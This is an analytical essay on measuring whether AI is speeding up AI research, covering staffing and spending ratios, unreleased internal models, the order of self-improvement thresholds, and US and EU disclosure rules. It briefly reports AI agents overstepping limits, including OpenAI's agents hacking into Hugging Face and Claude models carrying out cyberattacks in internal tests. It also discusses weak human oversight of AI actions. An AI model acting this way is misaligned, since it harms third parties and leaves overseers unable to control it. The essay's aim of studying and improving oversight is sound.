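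AI's share of research spending can also understate how much of the work AI does, because agents can be cheaper than people. Suppose agents do 90 percent of Larch's research work at a tenth of what people would cost. Larch then spends $9 on agents for every $10 it spends on people, so people still account for more than half the total.

At the daily rates OpenAI reported for August, its median researcher by agent usage would use more than $150,000 worth of AI, at customer prices, over a year of 250 working days. Each researcher in the top tenth would use more than $1.75 million worth. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

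The measure also depends on what a company counts as labour. If Larch dismisses employees who write training examples and buys the examples from a contractor instead, its staff costs fall even though people still do the work. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the capital share, which measures how far a process could run without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This version is closer to the idea of self-sustaining AI research, but nobody could calculate it from one company's accounts.

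### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's October 26 filing, part of its preparations to sell shares, gave its computing costs for each quarter from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. Parekh plotted these costs against revenue. They include the cost of serving customers, so they can't be used directly in the formula. In September, Anthropic had also published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power, one of three measurements it proposed for AI companies. An outsider could estimate the numerator by multiplying each quarter's cost by the research share in that snapshot. The estimate would depend on how the company defines research, and the share may have been different in other quarters.

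When employees are already a small part of a company's budget, replacing them barely raises the capital share of its spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's long-term computing commitments at roughly $800 billion as of late October. Employing 5,000 people for ten years, at an assumed $1 million a year each, would cost $50 billion. Computing would make up 94 percent of the combined total, and dismissing every employee would add only six points. The commitments also cover customers' use, so the 94 percent is not the capital share of research spending.

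Pay in shares can distort the staff side of the ratio. Many start-ups grant shares that employees fully own only after the company lists on a stock exchange, and the accounts may then record several years of pay in a single quarter. The capital share would drop sharply that quarter, even if the research had not changed. Anthropic's accounts have already swung for a similar reason. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion to the company's rising value, which forced it to revalue its convertible notes.

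### How late the figures arrive

The October 26 filing had full results only through June, so its newest complete figures were almost four months old. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic was hiding its third-quarter results, since 26 days is too short to prepare full statements to the required standard. Anthropic classed itself as a non-accelerated filer in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The US regulator's long-standing rules give such a company 45 days to file a quarterly report and 90 days to file an annual one. Only the annual report has to describe the workforce, and it does not have to count researchers separately.

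Headcount also reacts slowly. Suppose 10 percent of Larch's 1,000 researchers leave each year, and in January Larch decides that AI is good enough that the company no longer needs to replace those who leave. By the end of March it has lost 25, too few to distinguish from ordinary turnover. It will not have lost 100 until December, and the annual report may not come out until the end of the following March, almost fifteen months after the decision.

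Several quarters of figures, broken down by type of work, could still support a claim that AI was replacing researchers. Research staff would have to fall while spending on AI agents rose, and new models would have to keep improving at least as fast as before. Sales staff would also have to keep growing, which would make a shortage of money an unlikely cause. An investigator would need to check that the missing researchers had not become contractors or left for rivals. If only junior posts disappeared while senior hiring and pay rose, the more likely explanation would be that AI was doing entry-level work and making experienced researchers more valuable.

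The same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be harder to attribute to one company's strategy. But collecting four quarterly reports takes at least thirteen months from the start of the first quarter, and by then a company that had doubled its pace would have made more than two years of progress at its old rate.

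## Unreleased models and which thresholds are crossed inside first

Staffing figures reach the public late because companies report them only every few months. Benchmark scores are also late, because outsiders cannot test a model until its developer releases it. Until then, the developer's staff can use the model to build its successor. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models before release was not an adequate way to manage their risks.

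By late 2026, the leading companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult to control in internal tests, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Employees were also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If a company did that, the public could not test the models most likely to cross a self-improvement threshold.

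### The record of unreleased models

The gaps in this table are minimums because each starts from the earliest date on record for a model, which may be well after most staff began using it.

| Model | Earliest date on record | Later status | Shortest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | OpenAI previewed it on December 20, 2024 | Released on April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff were using it in March 2026 | Introduced in April | Unclear, probably weeks |
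| Claude Model 2 | Anthropic's staff were using it on July 15, 2026 | No plans to release it as of August 14 | 30 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI had delayed its release by August 10, 2026 | Still unreleased on September 1 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI published its proofs on October 6, 2026 | Still unreleased on November 24, according to Mills | 49 days |

Mythos Preview was a big step up from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from an estimate of the size of that step. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. A company can therefore make a large hidden advance with little self-improvement, so an outsider who learns only that a much better model exists can't conclude that AI built it.

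Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used the model "heavily" and the company had no plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that researchers used it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. Even if that is true, a model that researchers use heavily can speed up research.

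Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index, or about a month of progress. The gap was wider on CoBench, an internal test of finding the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff once solved. Model 2 found 62.8 percent of the causes, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not try to give it a wide range of other skills. If so, an index of general ability would understate how much it helped with research.

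The CoBench gap also needs some caution. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, higher than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If a newer model can score four or five points below an older one, Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview is suggestive at best.

OpenAI deliberately delayed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) linked the delay to a wider change in thinking after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. On September 1, OpenAI promised a broad release soon, but with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A model can therefore be released before the public can test everything it can do.

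The sources in Mills's report worked close to the models, but they were anonymous and gave no scores, so "far more powerful" could mean three months of progress or a year. Neither company's quoted reply disputed that such models exist. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". There is also some public evidence of what these models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof shows that the model is extraordinary at mathematics, but not how much it helps with AI research.

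### How much progress a release lag hides

Multiplying the release lag by the acceleration factor gives an estimate of how much progress the public cannot see. If a company takes four months to release a model and is improving its models at twice the old pace, the public is behind by what would have been eight months of progress at the old pace. Without the acceleration, it would be four months behind.

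| Release lag | Hidden at the old pace | At twice the pace | At five times | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |

The right-hand columns are more plausible than they look. OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes a scenario in which automation compounds and produces an effective scale-up of 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year. Anthropic's policy uses ninefold growth as its example of a year's progress. If that is a normal year, the scenario implies an acceleration factor of about 3 to 10.

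The multiplication assumes that the pace stayed the same throughout the lag. If the pace rose steadily from two to four times the old rate over four months, it would average three times the old rate, and the public would be behind by a year of progress at the old rate.

A steady lag delays the public's view of progress without distorting it. Once the faster models start to come out, the public sees the same slope as the staff, four months late. A changing lag is worse, because it changes the slope:

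| Release lag over one year | Actual pace inside | Pace the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 months | 2 times the old rate | 2 times |
| Grows from 4 to 10 months | 2 times | 1 time |
| Grows from 4 to 16 months | 2 times | No progress |
| Shrinks from 4 months to 1 | 1 time | 1.25 times |

In the second row, the public's models are four months behind the company's newest at the start of the year and ten months behind at the end, so the public receives only six months of the company's work in twelve months. At double pace, those six months contain as much progress as a year did at the old rate, so the pace appears unchanged to the public. If the lag grows by *g* months each month, the public sees the actual pace multiplied by 1 − *g*.

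A company has more reason to hold models back when they are improving quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic respond to faster progress with longer safety reviews, their public models could show no acceleration. Conversely, a company that hurries its releases before selling shares would seem to be speeding up even if its research was not.

A model that the company never releases has no release lag, but its lead over public models ends when the company releases another model that is at least as good. If the Claude models that Anthropic introduced in November match Model 2, Model 2 was ahead of public models for about four months. If Anthropic keeps its best models for itself and sells weaker ones, the lead could grow by a month every month, as in the table's third row.

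### Which date to give a model

An analyst who puts released and unreleased models on the same chart, as METR did at Anthropic, needs one rule for dating them all. Suppose a hypothetical company, Larch, gives its staff a new model every six months. Each model is six points better than the last, and Larch releases it to the public three months after staff get it. The newest public model reached staff in month 30 and the public in month 33. The next model reached staff in month 36 and is still unreleased.

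If the analyst uses release dates for the public models and internal dates for the unreleased ones, Larch seems to have gained six points in three months, when the gain actually took six months. The chart would show the rate of progress doubling where the unreleased models begin, which is where the analyst was looking for an acceleration.

Dating every model from when most of the company's staff could use it avoids this mistake, and it works for models that are never released. It is the best date for studying self-improvement, since a model cannot do much for a company's research until researchers have it. The end of training would be too early, because a company trains many versions that few people ever use. The first internal use can also be too early, because access may be limited. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better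 controls.

An outsider rarely knows when most staff got a model, so applying the rule requires inside access. Even METR had to rely on data from Anthropic because, as Lorica notes, it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

### Would insiders always be first?

One reason to expect each threshold to be crossed inside a company first is that a developer's staff can use a model before its customers can. If a released model has the ability that a threshold describes, it had that ability inside the company before release. Competition can shorten the delay between internal use and release, but staff will still have the model first unless the delay disappears entirely.

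This holds only for the company with the best models. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal ones do. Anthropic's customers could then gain more from AI than OpenAI's staff, unless OpenAI's staff also used Claude. Most people at Google DeepMind may already be using Anthropic's models, according to the same post. A company in second or third place might therefore cross a threshold because of another company's AI. Outsiders can also treat the best public model's abilities as a rough minimum for what any company allowed to use it can do.

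Developers can also give their models far more computing power than ordinary users can, something like 10,000 times more according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes. That figure is loose, but the effect can be large even at much smaller ratios. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a research problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct answer. A customer who makes ten attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting a solution, while a company that makes 500 has a 99 percent chance. The model would seem to the company to have crossed a threshold, but not to the customer.

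But a popular model has millions of users, and some of them will try things that never occurred to its developer. Academics outside OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a new spanning-tree algorithm. Customers may be the first to notice an ability, especially now that Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer capture improvements in its models. However, GPT-6.2 Astra already had the ability when OpenAI's staff were using it, so a discovery by customers affects who first knows that a threshold was crossed more than where it was crossed. Customers also cannot cross a threshold based on a developer's pace of progress, because they do not train its models.

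Private code and data should also help insiders. A company can train a model on its own codebase and records of past experiments, then connect it to the tools its researchers use. Model 2's results fit this idea, because it has a small lead in general ability and a larger one on Anthropic's own research problems.

However, a company's own work may be harder for AI than public tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models have a shorter time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's task suite. Old code, unwritten conventions and unclear goals could all contribute. Private data may only offset these difficulties, so the argument from private data is weaker than those from access and computing power.

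Companies may also keep a strong model to themselves because it could be dangerous, as OpenAI feared with Astra, or because it could help competitors. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and the same reasoning could apply to a model that is unusually good at AI research. Governments can also delay a release. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives complained in June about officials' ad hoc decisions on access.

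The commercial pressure to release is strong, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies followed their warnings with bigger models and plans to sell shares. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety. A close rival with open weights would further weaken the case for withholding a model, because keeping it private would protect little if anyone could download one with the same abilities. Outsiders could test the downloadable model as much as they liked, but that would not tell them when the leading company had first had those abilities.

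Leaks and incidents can also reveal that a powerful unreleased model exists, but they seldom come with the measurements needed to compare it with a threshold. Mills's report relied on more than two dozen people who talked, and SiliconANGLE reported that an unreleased model was responsible for one of the cyberattacks that Claude models carried out during Anthropic's internal tests.

Access alone therefore makes the leading company's staff the first to have a model that crosses a threshold. Computing power and private data may widen their lead, but competition, leaks and open-weight rivals may shorten the time before everyone else finds out.

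### A task list for AI research

To work out which threshold will be crossed first, it helps to know what tasks make up AI research. Knowing only that thresholds are crossed inside AI companies before outsiders see it doesn't settle the order. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of these tasks. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists includes the task of analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which is too vague to show what AI has taken over.

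Epoch AI's version covers only AI research at frontier companies. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. One category, for example, concerns running things, and it contains three groups of tasks: watching over training runs and evaluations, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to customers stable. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever it thought AI would take over the parts at very different times. It then rated how far current AI automates each one:

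| Rating | AI's role |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not used |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI assigned the ratings itself and calls them quite subjective. They are useful mainly because they separate questions that a single percentage combines. If a company reported ratings for the whole list every quarter, outside observers could see which parts of research AI had taken over and match a rise in a benchmark score to the tasks the benchmark covers.

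An average of the ratings would be a poor threshold, because a few tasks can slow down all the others. Suppose AI takes over 54 of 60 tasks and does them instantly, but the other six used to take a quarter of the staff's time. Research can then go at most four times as fast, even though AI does 90 percent of the tasks. If those six tasks include deciding which experiments get the scarce chips, bad decisions could also waste much of the AI's work on the other tasks.

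### The likely order of crossing

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check easily. Redwood Research estimates that models' time horizon on easily verified programming tasks that need few new ideas is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thinks that more than 100 times is plausible. The researcher who made the estimate had expected a factor of only about 4. This suggests that AI will take over work with quick, clear feedback first and work with slow, expensive or disputed feedback last.

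**Routine coding** is the first threshold, and the leading companies have very probably crossed it already. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. On Epoch AI's scale, much of this work would be a 4, since engineers still set the goals and supervise. Outsiders would first see the same ability when a released coding agent works on open-source projects, where anyone can read the result. Because companies sell coding agents, they have little reason to hide this ability for long.

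**Running experiments** comes next, and includes writing the code for a test, starting it, noticing when something goes wrong and fixing it. OpenAI's agents were already doing this work by September. Outsiders can observe some of it too, because anyone can ask a released model to run small training experiments, as METR did with the NanoGPT speedrun. But few outsiders have the cluster of tens of thousands of chips needed to test whether an agent can rescue a failing run at that scale.

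AI would then have to **lead whole projects**, from a rough goal to a finished result. That requires a rating of 4 or higher on a long chain of different tasks, including some that depend on judgment. The main evidence is Anthropic's 26 percent estimate for August. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

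Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If Claude's share was 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, a straight line reaches 50 percent in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 50 percent in October 2026. The shares also don't show whether Claude leads the projects that matter most. Outsiders would probably first see AI lead projects in fields where people publish their methods. That has begun in theoretical computer science, where academics have credited released models with the main ideas in their work.

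The pace of progress can double before AI leads most projects. In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met its doubling threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic estimated that Claude had led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August. Observers who wait for AI to take over research before looking for an acceleration may therefore look too late.

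**Autonomous work on the most important parts of training** is even harder, because feedback is slow and expensive. These parts include choosing the data and design for a very large run, and deciding whether a method that worked in a small test deserves a large share of the company's chips. Epoch AI divided these tasks especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will have the necessary "taste".

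There is little public evidence that AI does this work alone. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is evidence that people were still responsible for the largest advances in early 2026. METR later found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of most of the strongest evidence. Outsiders would most likely see only the effect, when the company released a model better than expected from the trend. By then the work would be months old, and a larger training run or a human idea could explain the improvement equally well. Of the thresholds in this order, this is the one a company could most easily cross without outsiders noticing.

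**Replacing the research staff** comes last, because it requires AI to do everything else on the list as well as the staff do, at an acceptable cost. Anthropic concluded in August that its models could not yet do this. It thinks a model might be able to once it scores about 85 percent on CoBench, and Model 2 scored 22 points below that. If scores kept rising by eight points every four months, as they did between Mythos Preview and Model 2, a model would reach that level around the middle of 2027. Two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly as the score fell with Mythos 5. CoBench also tests whether a model can explain a problem that someone has already chosen and solved, but choosing the problem is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

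Junior staff are closer to being replaceable by AI than senior staff. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers think AI could replace junior employees within several months. Outsiders might first notice such replacement through fewer job advertisements for entry-level researchers. They could take much longer to notice that the company can do without its senior staff if it keeps employing them.

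The order could still be different. Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. Such an AI might never write a memo about its findings, for example, if it had a better way to pass them to other AI systems. Ratings of human tasks could then stay low while progress sped up, and someone inside the company would have to notice the change from the pace of improvement.

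## Reporting laws and proposals for disclosure

A company's staff will usually be the first to have a model that crosses a self-improvement threshold, so the public can learn of it promptly only if the company discloses it. Three US states and the European Union require the largest developers to report on the dangers of their models, and some of these reports cover models that only employees can use. But none of the four requires developers to report how much AI is speeding up their research.

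### What developers must report

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its stricter duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The table draws mainly on a comparison by METR (2026).

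| Regime | Most relevant provision | Who receives the report | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (section 22757.12(d)) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No duty to publish the summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kind of summary | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, from January 2027 | No duty to publish the summaries |
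| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties like California's, plus an outside audit of whether the developer followed its safety framework (section 10(d)) | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive a redacted audit report | Yearly, from January 2028 | A summary and the redacted report |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety report on each new model (Commitment 7) | European AI Office | Before the model goes on the EU market | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |

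The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes New York's wording of the quarterly duty, which is almost identical to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to state whether internal use was involved.

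California lawmakers dropped from their bill a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of the models they use internally, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The bill's stricter duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for violating one of them can be at most 0.2 percent of a company's revenue for the year. Reports of safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 2027, the state will publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will include only anonymous, combined information.

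The public can read each large developer's safety framework. In California, the framework must cover internal use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it must explain the company's risk assessments and safeguards before the company makes extensive internal use of a new model. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a self-improvement threshold gains some legal force once a company includes it. But the company chooses the wording and can leave the threshold vague. If a company's framework promises to measure its pace of progress, Illinois auditors will be able to check whether it did so. They will not have to judge whether the result was correct, because the audit covers only procedure.

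### Crossing a threshold with nothing to report

Suppose Larch, the invented company, gives its researchers a new model in January, and by March its models are improving twice as fast as before. Larch assesses the model and concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely. California receives a summary of the assessment, but the summary does not have to mention the doubling. The state defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Faster research is not a listed cause, though a company might mention it as something that makes loss of control more likely.

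Larch has no incident to report either, since nobody has been harmed, nobody has stolen the model, and the model has not deceived its developers. If Larch never releases the model, it does not have to publish a report on it. The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that only builds other models seems to fit that exclusion. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

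Larch could therefore pass a doubling threshold like Anthropic's, or either of Google's self-improvement levels, and have no legal duty to tell anyone. If it chose to mention the doubling in its quarterly summary, California might learn of it up to three months after it happened.

The quarterly duty does not cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, because its revenue is below $500 million. The wording "any assessment" also gives covered companies a reason to assess less, since a company that never measures its acceleration has nothing to summarise. Their frameworks limit this by committing them to some assessments, but the companies choose which ones.

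An employee could still speak up. California protects staff responsible for risk who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and any employee in the state who reports a violation of the law. A doubling of pace is not in itself a danger of that kind or a violation. An employee could report Larch for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the Assembly's analysis notes an exemption for statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company whose best estimate of its acceleration factor is 1.9 could probably say in good faith that it had not reached 2. METR thinks Illinois may go further and protect an employee who takes evidence of a violation to the press.

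### What a share offering adds

A company that sells shares to the US public must describe the main risks to investors in its registration statement. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, they weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter. Suppose Larch expects $20 billion in sales next year and sees a 10 percent chance of reaching a threshold at which its own policy would delay a model. If the delay would cost $8 billion, the expected loss is $800 million, or 4 percent of expected sales, and a careful lawyer would probably want the registration statement to disclose the risk.

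The potential liability under this duty is much larger than California's fine. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something that makes it misleading, buyers can sue for their losses, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. If Larch sells $10 billion of shares that then fall by a fifth, the claims could reach $2 billion. Courts have also found it misleading to say that something might happen when it already has, so a company that says it "may" reach a threshold has to update the wording when it does. Anthropic's two statements about its doubling threshold in November, eight days apart, both came in such filings.

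As a way to check thresholds, however, this route has several weaknesses:

- Buyers can claim only if they lose money. If news of a crossing would have raised the share price, those who bought in ignorance have nothing to sue for.
- The company decides what is material, and the regulator reviews the document without testing any models. A sentence that a threshold has been met can satisfy investors without a single measurement.
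- Size matters. A delay that would be vital to Anthropic's investors might be too small to mention for Alphabet, which also sells advertising and cloud services.
- US rules do not require a listed company to announce every important fact at once. It reports every quarter, and within days for certain events, such as bankruptcy or a change of auditor. Crossing an AI threshold is not one of them.

An offering is much more useful for forcing a company to commit to a public position at a particular time than for helping outsiders find out whether that position is right.

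### Measures that companies could report

Since the laws leave out the most relevant numbers, several groups have proposed what to collect. Chan and colleagues have the longest list, with 14 metrics that include headcount and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Six of the other metrics are the most directly relevant to thresholds.

One measure a company could disclose is the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The company can calculate this from models it has already trained, though it may have to run extra tests. If the reduction rises from 50 percent a year to 75 percent, the company's methods are improving twice as fast, because a 75 percent reduction is two halvings and a 50 percent reduction is one.

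Controlled trials could compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. If AI alone did best, that would strongly suggest a company could hand that kind of work over to AI. If people with AI did best, the people would still be adding something. Chan and colleagues point out that either result could embarrass a company, since the first might alarm the public about jobs and the second could undercut its advertising. A company should therefore announce each trial before running it, so that outsiders can tell if it never publishes the result.

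Software could record how researchers divide their time. These records would narrow the range of uplift estimates that outsiders can calculate from Anthropic's code output. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking raises privacy concerns, which a company could reduce by reporting totals for whole teams.

A breakdown of computing use would show whether a growing share went to AI agents, as we would expect if agents were doing more of the research. But companies also run models to generate training data, and an outsider could mistake that for agents doing research. Chan and colleagues think third parties can begin to estimate this breakdown from public sources.

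The remaining two measures concern authority. A company could survey its staff about AI's role each time it makes a major decision, such as which research to prioritise or whether to start a large training run. It could also list the actions its AI systems may take without human approval. The list takes little work to produce and is easy to compare between quarters, but it doesn't show how carefully people review the actions that do need approval. An employee who approves 300 requests an hour provides little oversight. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose tracking how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects under different levels of review.

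### Public, confidential or averaged

Toner and colleagues reported that participants at their workshop broadly supported more transparency but did not agree on whether to make it mandatory. In one option they describe, companies would give detailed information to the government and a more general version to the public. The government could start with voluntary partnerships through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report.

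Some participants who had worked in government warned that mandatory disclosure could backfire. Companies were already sharing information informally, and a strict legal duty might lead their lawyers to restrict what staff said. A law could also fix a list of indicators that soon went out of date. That risk is a good argument for letting an agency revise the list, but a weaker one against having any legal duty. Informal sharing depends on goodwill, and companies are likely to be least willing to share when they have something awkward to report.

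METR wants companies to disclose information about models they have not released. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's argument that companies should share more about training and internal capabilities. METR concedes that disclosure could help competitors and discourage companies from looking for risks. It suggests sharing the most sensitive facts only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR has separately proposed better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

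In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues that much of the evidence should be public. Rival companies mostly learn about safety from what the others publish, because social and legal barriers make it hard to exchange detailed information privately. Publication also lets scientists outside the industry test the reasoning, and they gain less than employees do from faster AI development. A common objection is that publishing helps rivals, but on her argument that help is a benefit when the information concerns safety, though it remains a drawback when the information would help them train stronger models.

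*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Cotra proposed that each company publish its highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford asking for disclosure closer to when a company notices a new capability. That could be faster, but it depends on the company deciding that it has noticed something. If the company stays silent, outsiders cannot tell whether nothing has happened or it is still deciding, whereas under a fixed schedule they can treat a missing report as a warning.

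Cotra also discussed having a third party collect each company's figures and publish one anonymous figure for the industry. She doubted that this would protect anyone, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess which was which. An average could also reveal companies' exact figures. If only two companies contribute, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. If three contribute and one announces its figure, the other two can work out each other's.

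An average can also hide what the public wants to know. If three companies have acceleration factors of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.5, the average of 1.7 doesn't show that one company has more than doubled its pace. Publishing the highest figure would fix this but prompt more guessing about whose it was. Outsiders also need to know which company has crossed a threshold, because safeguards apply to a particular company's models. Averages are better suited to sensitive background data, such as how the industry divides its computing power, which is one of the uses Chan and colleagues suggest for them.

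Alternatively, a government agency could collect the figures in confidence, as a central bank does with commercial banks. Cotra doubts this would work as well as publication, because researchers are still learning which indicators matter, and a small agency without enough technical staff might misread them or fail to persuade others in time. She compares this arrangement to a pandemic in which only the government could see the infection data. More money would help with staffing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

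Several federal proposals lean toward a stronger government role:

- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledged early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises the plan, CAISI would measure it, and federal law would adopt the main state rules and then override the states.
- Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.
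- DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described the plan closest to the gap in current law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

The AI Futures Project has proposed the most radical disclosure, as part of a deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see roughly anything one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs. Outsiders could then check almost any threshold. But a company that opened its research alone would reveal it all to its rivals, so the proposal depends on all companies doing so at once.

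### Matching facts to thresholds

Most thresholds need far less than that. For each kind, a short list of facts would let an outsider make a reasonable check:

| Threshold | Smallest useful set of facts | Who should hold them |
|---|---|---|
| An ability, such as doing all of a company's coding | Best internal score on agreed tests, the date most research staff got that model, and the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed | The public, while an evaluator checks that the company left out no better model |
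| Uplift, such as OpenAI's High level | Results of every controlled trial with internal models | The public, with individual records kept by an evaluator |
| Replacing research staff | Results and costs of AI and human teams on the same randomly chosen projects | An evaluator, with totals for the public |
| Pace of progress | Index score and internal date of every widely used model, back to the baseline period | The public |
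| AI's part in that pace | Computing used by AI research agents, computing for training and experiments, and research headcount | An evaluator or government agency |
| Compounding acceleration | Yearly gains in efficiency, and the total research effort by people and AI | An evaluator or agency, with the resulting estimate made public |

Cotra suggested measuring the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed. This is more informative than AI's share of code because it counts only work that people largely left to AI. A high share would support a claim that AI had taken over coding, but a low share could not rule it out, since a cautious company might require human review it no longer needed.

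The figure is also easy to distort once something depends on it. If AI handles ten changes alone and people handle ten others, the share is 50 percent. Splitting the AI's work into 90 small changes raises the share to 90 percent, even though the work is the same. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could combine the AI's changes into fewer, larger ones, or have employees click "approve" on work they hadn't read. An evaluator could catch both by inspecting a random sample of changes. Companies may want to look advanced to investors and harmless to regulators, so figures could be distorted in either direction and no single correction would work for all of them.

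A small trial of AI as a replacement for human teams can mislead even if AI succeeds every time. If AI matches human teams on 20 out of 20 randomly chosen projects, the result is still consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with AI failing on about one project in seven. Google's automation level requires a model that can do the work of any team, so a company would need to test many more projects, including unusual ones. It would also have to report the cost with the result, because Google's and Anthropic's thresholds both limit it.

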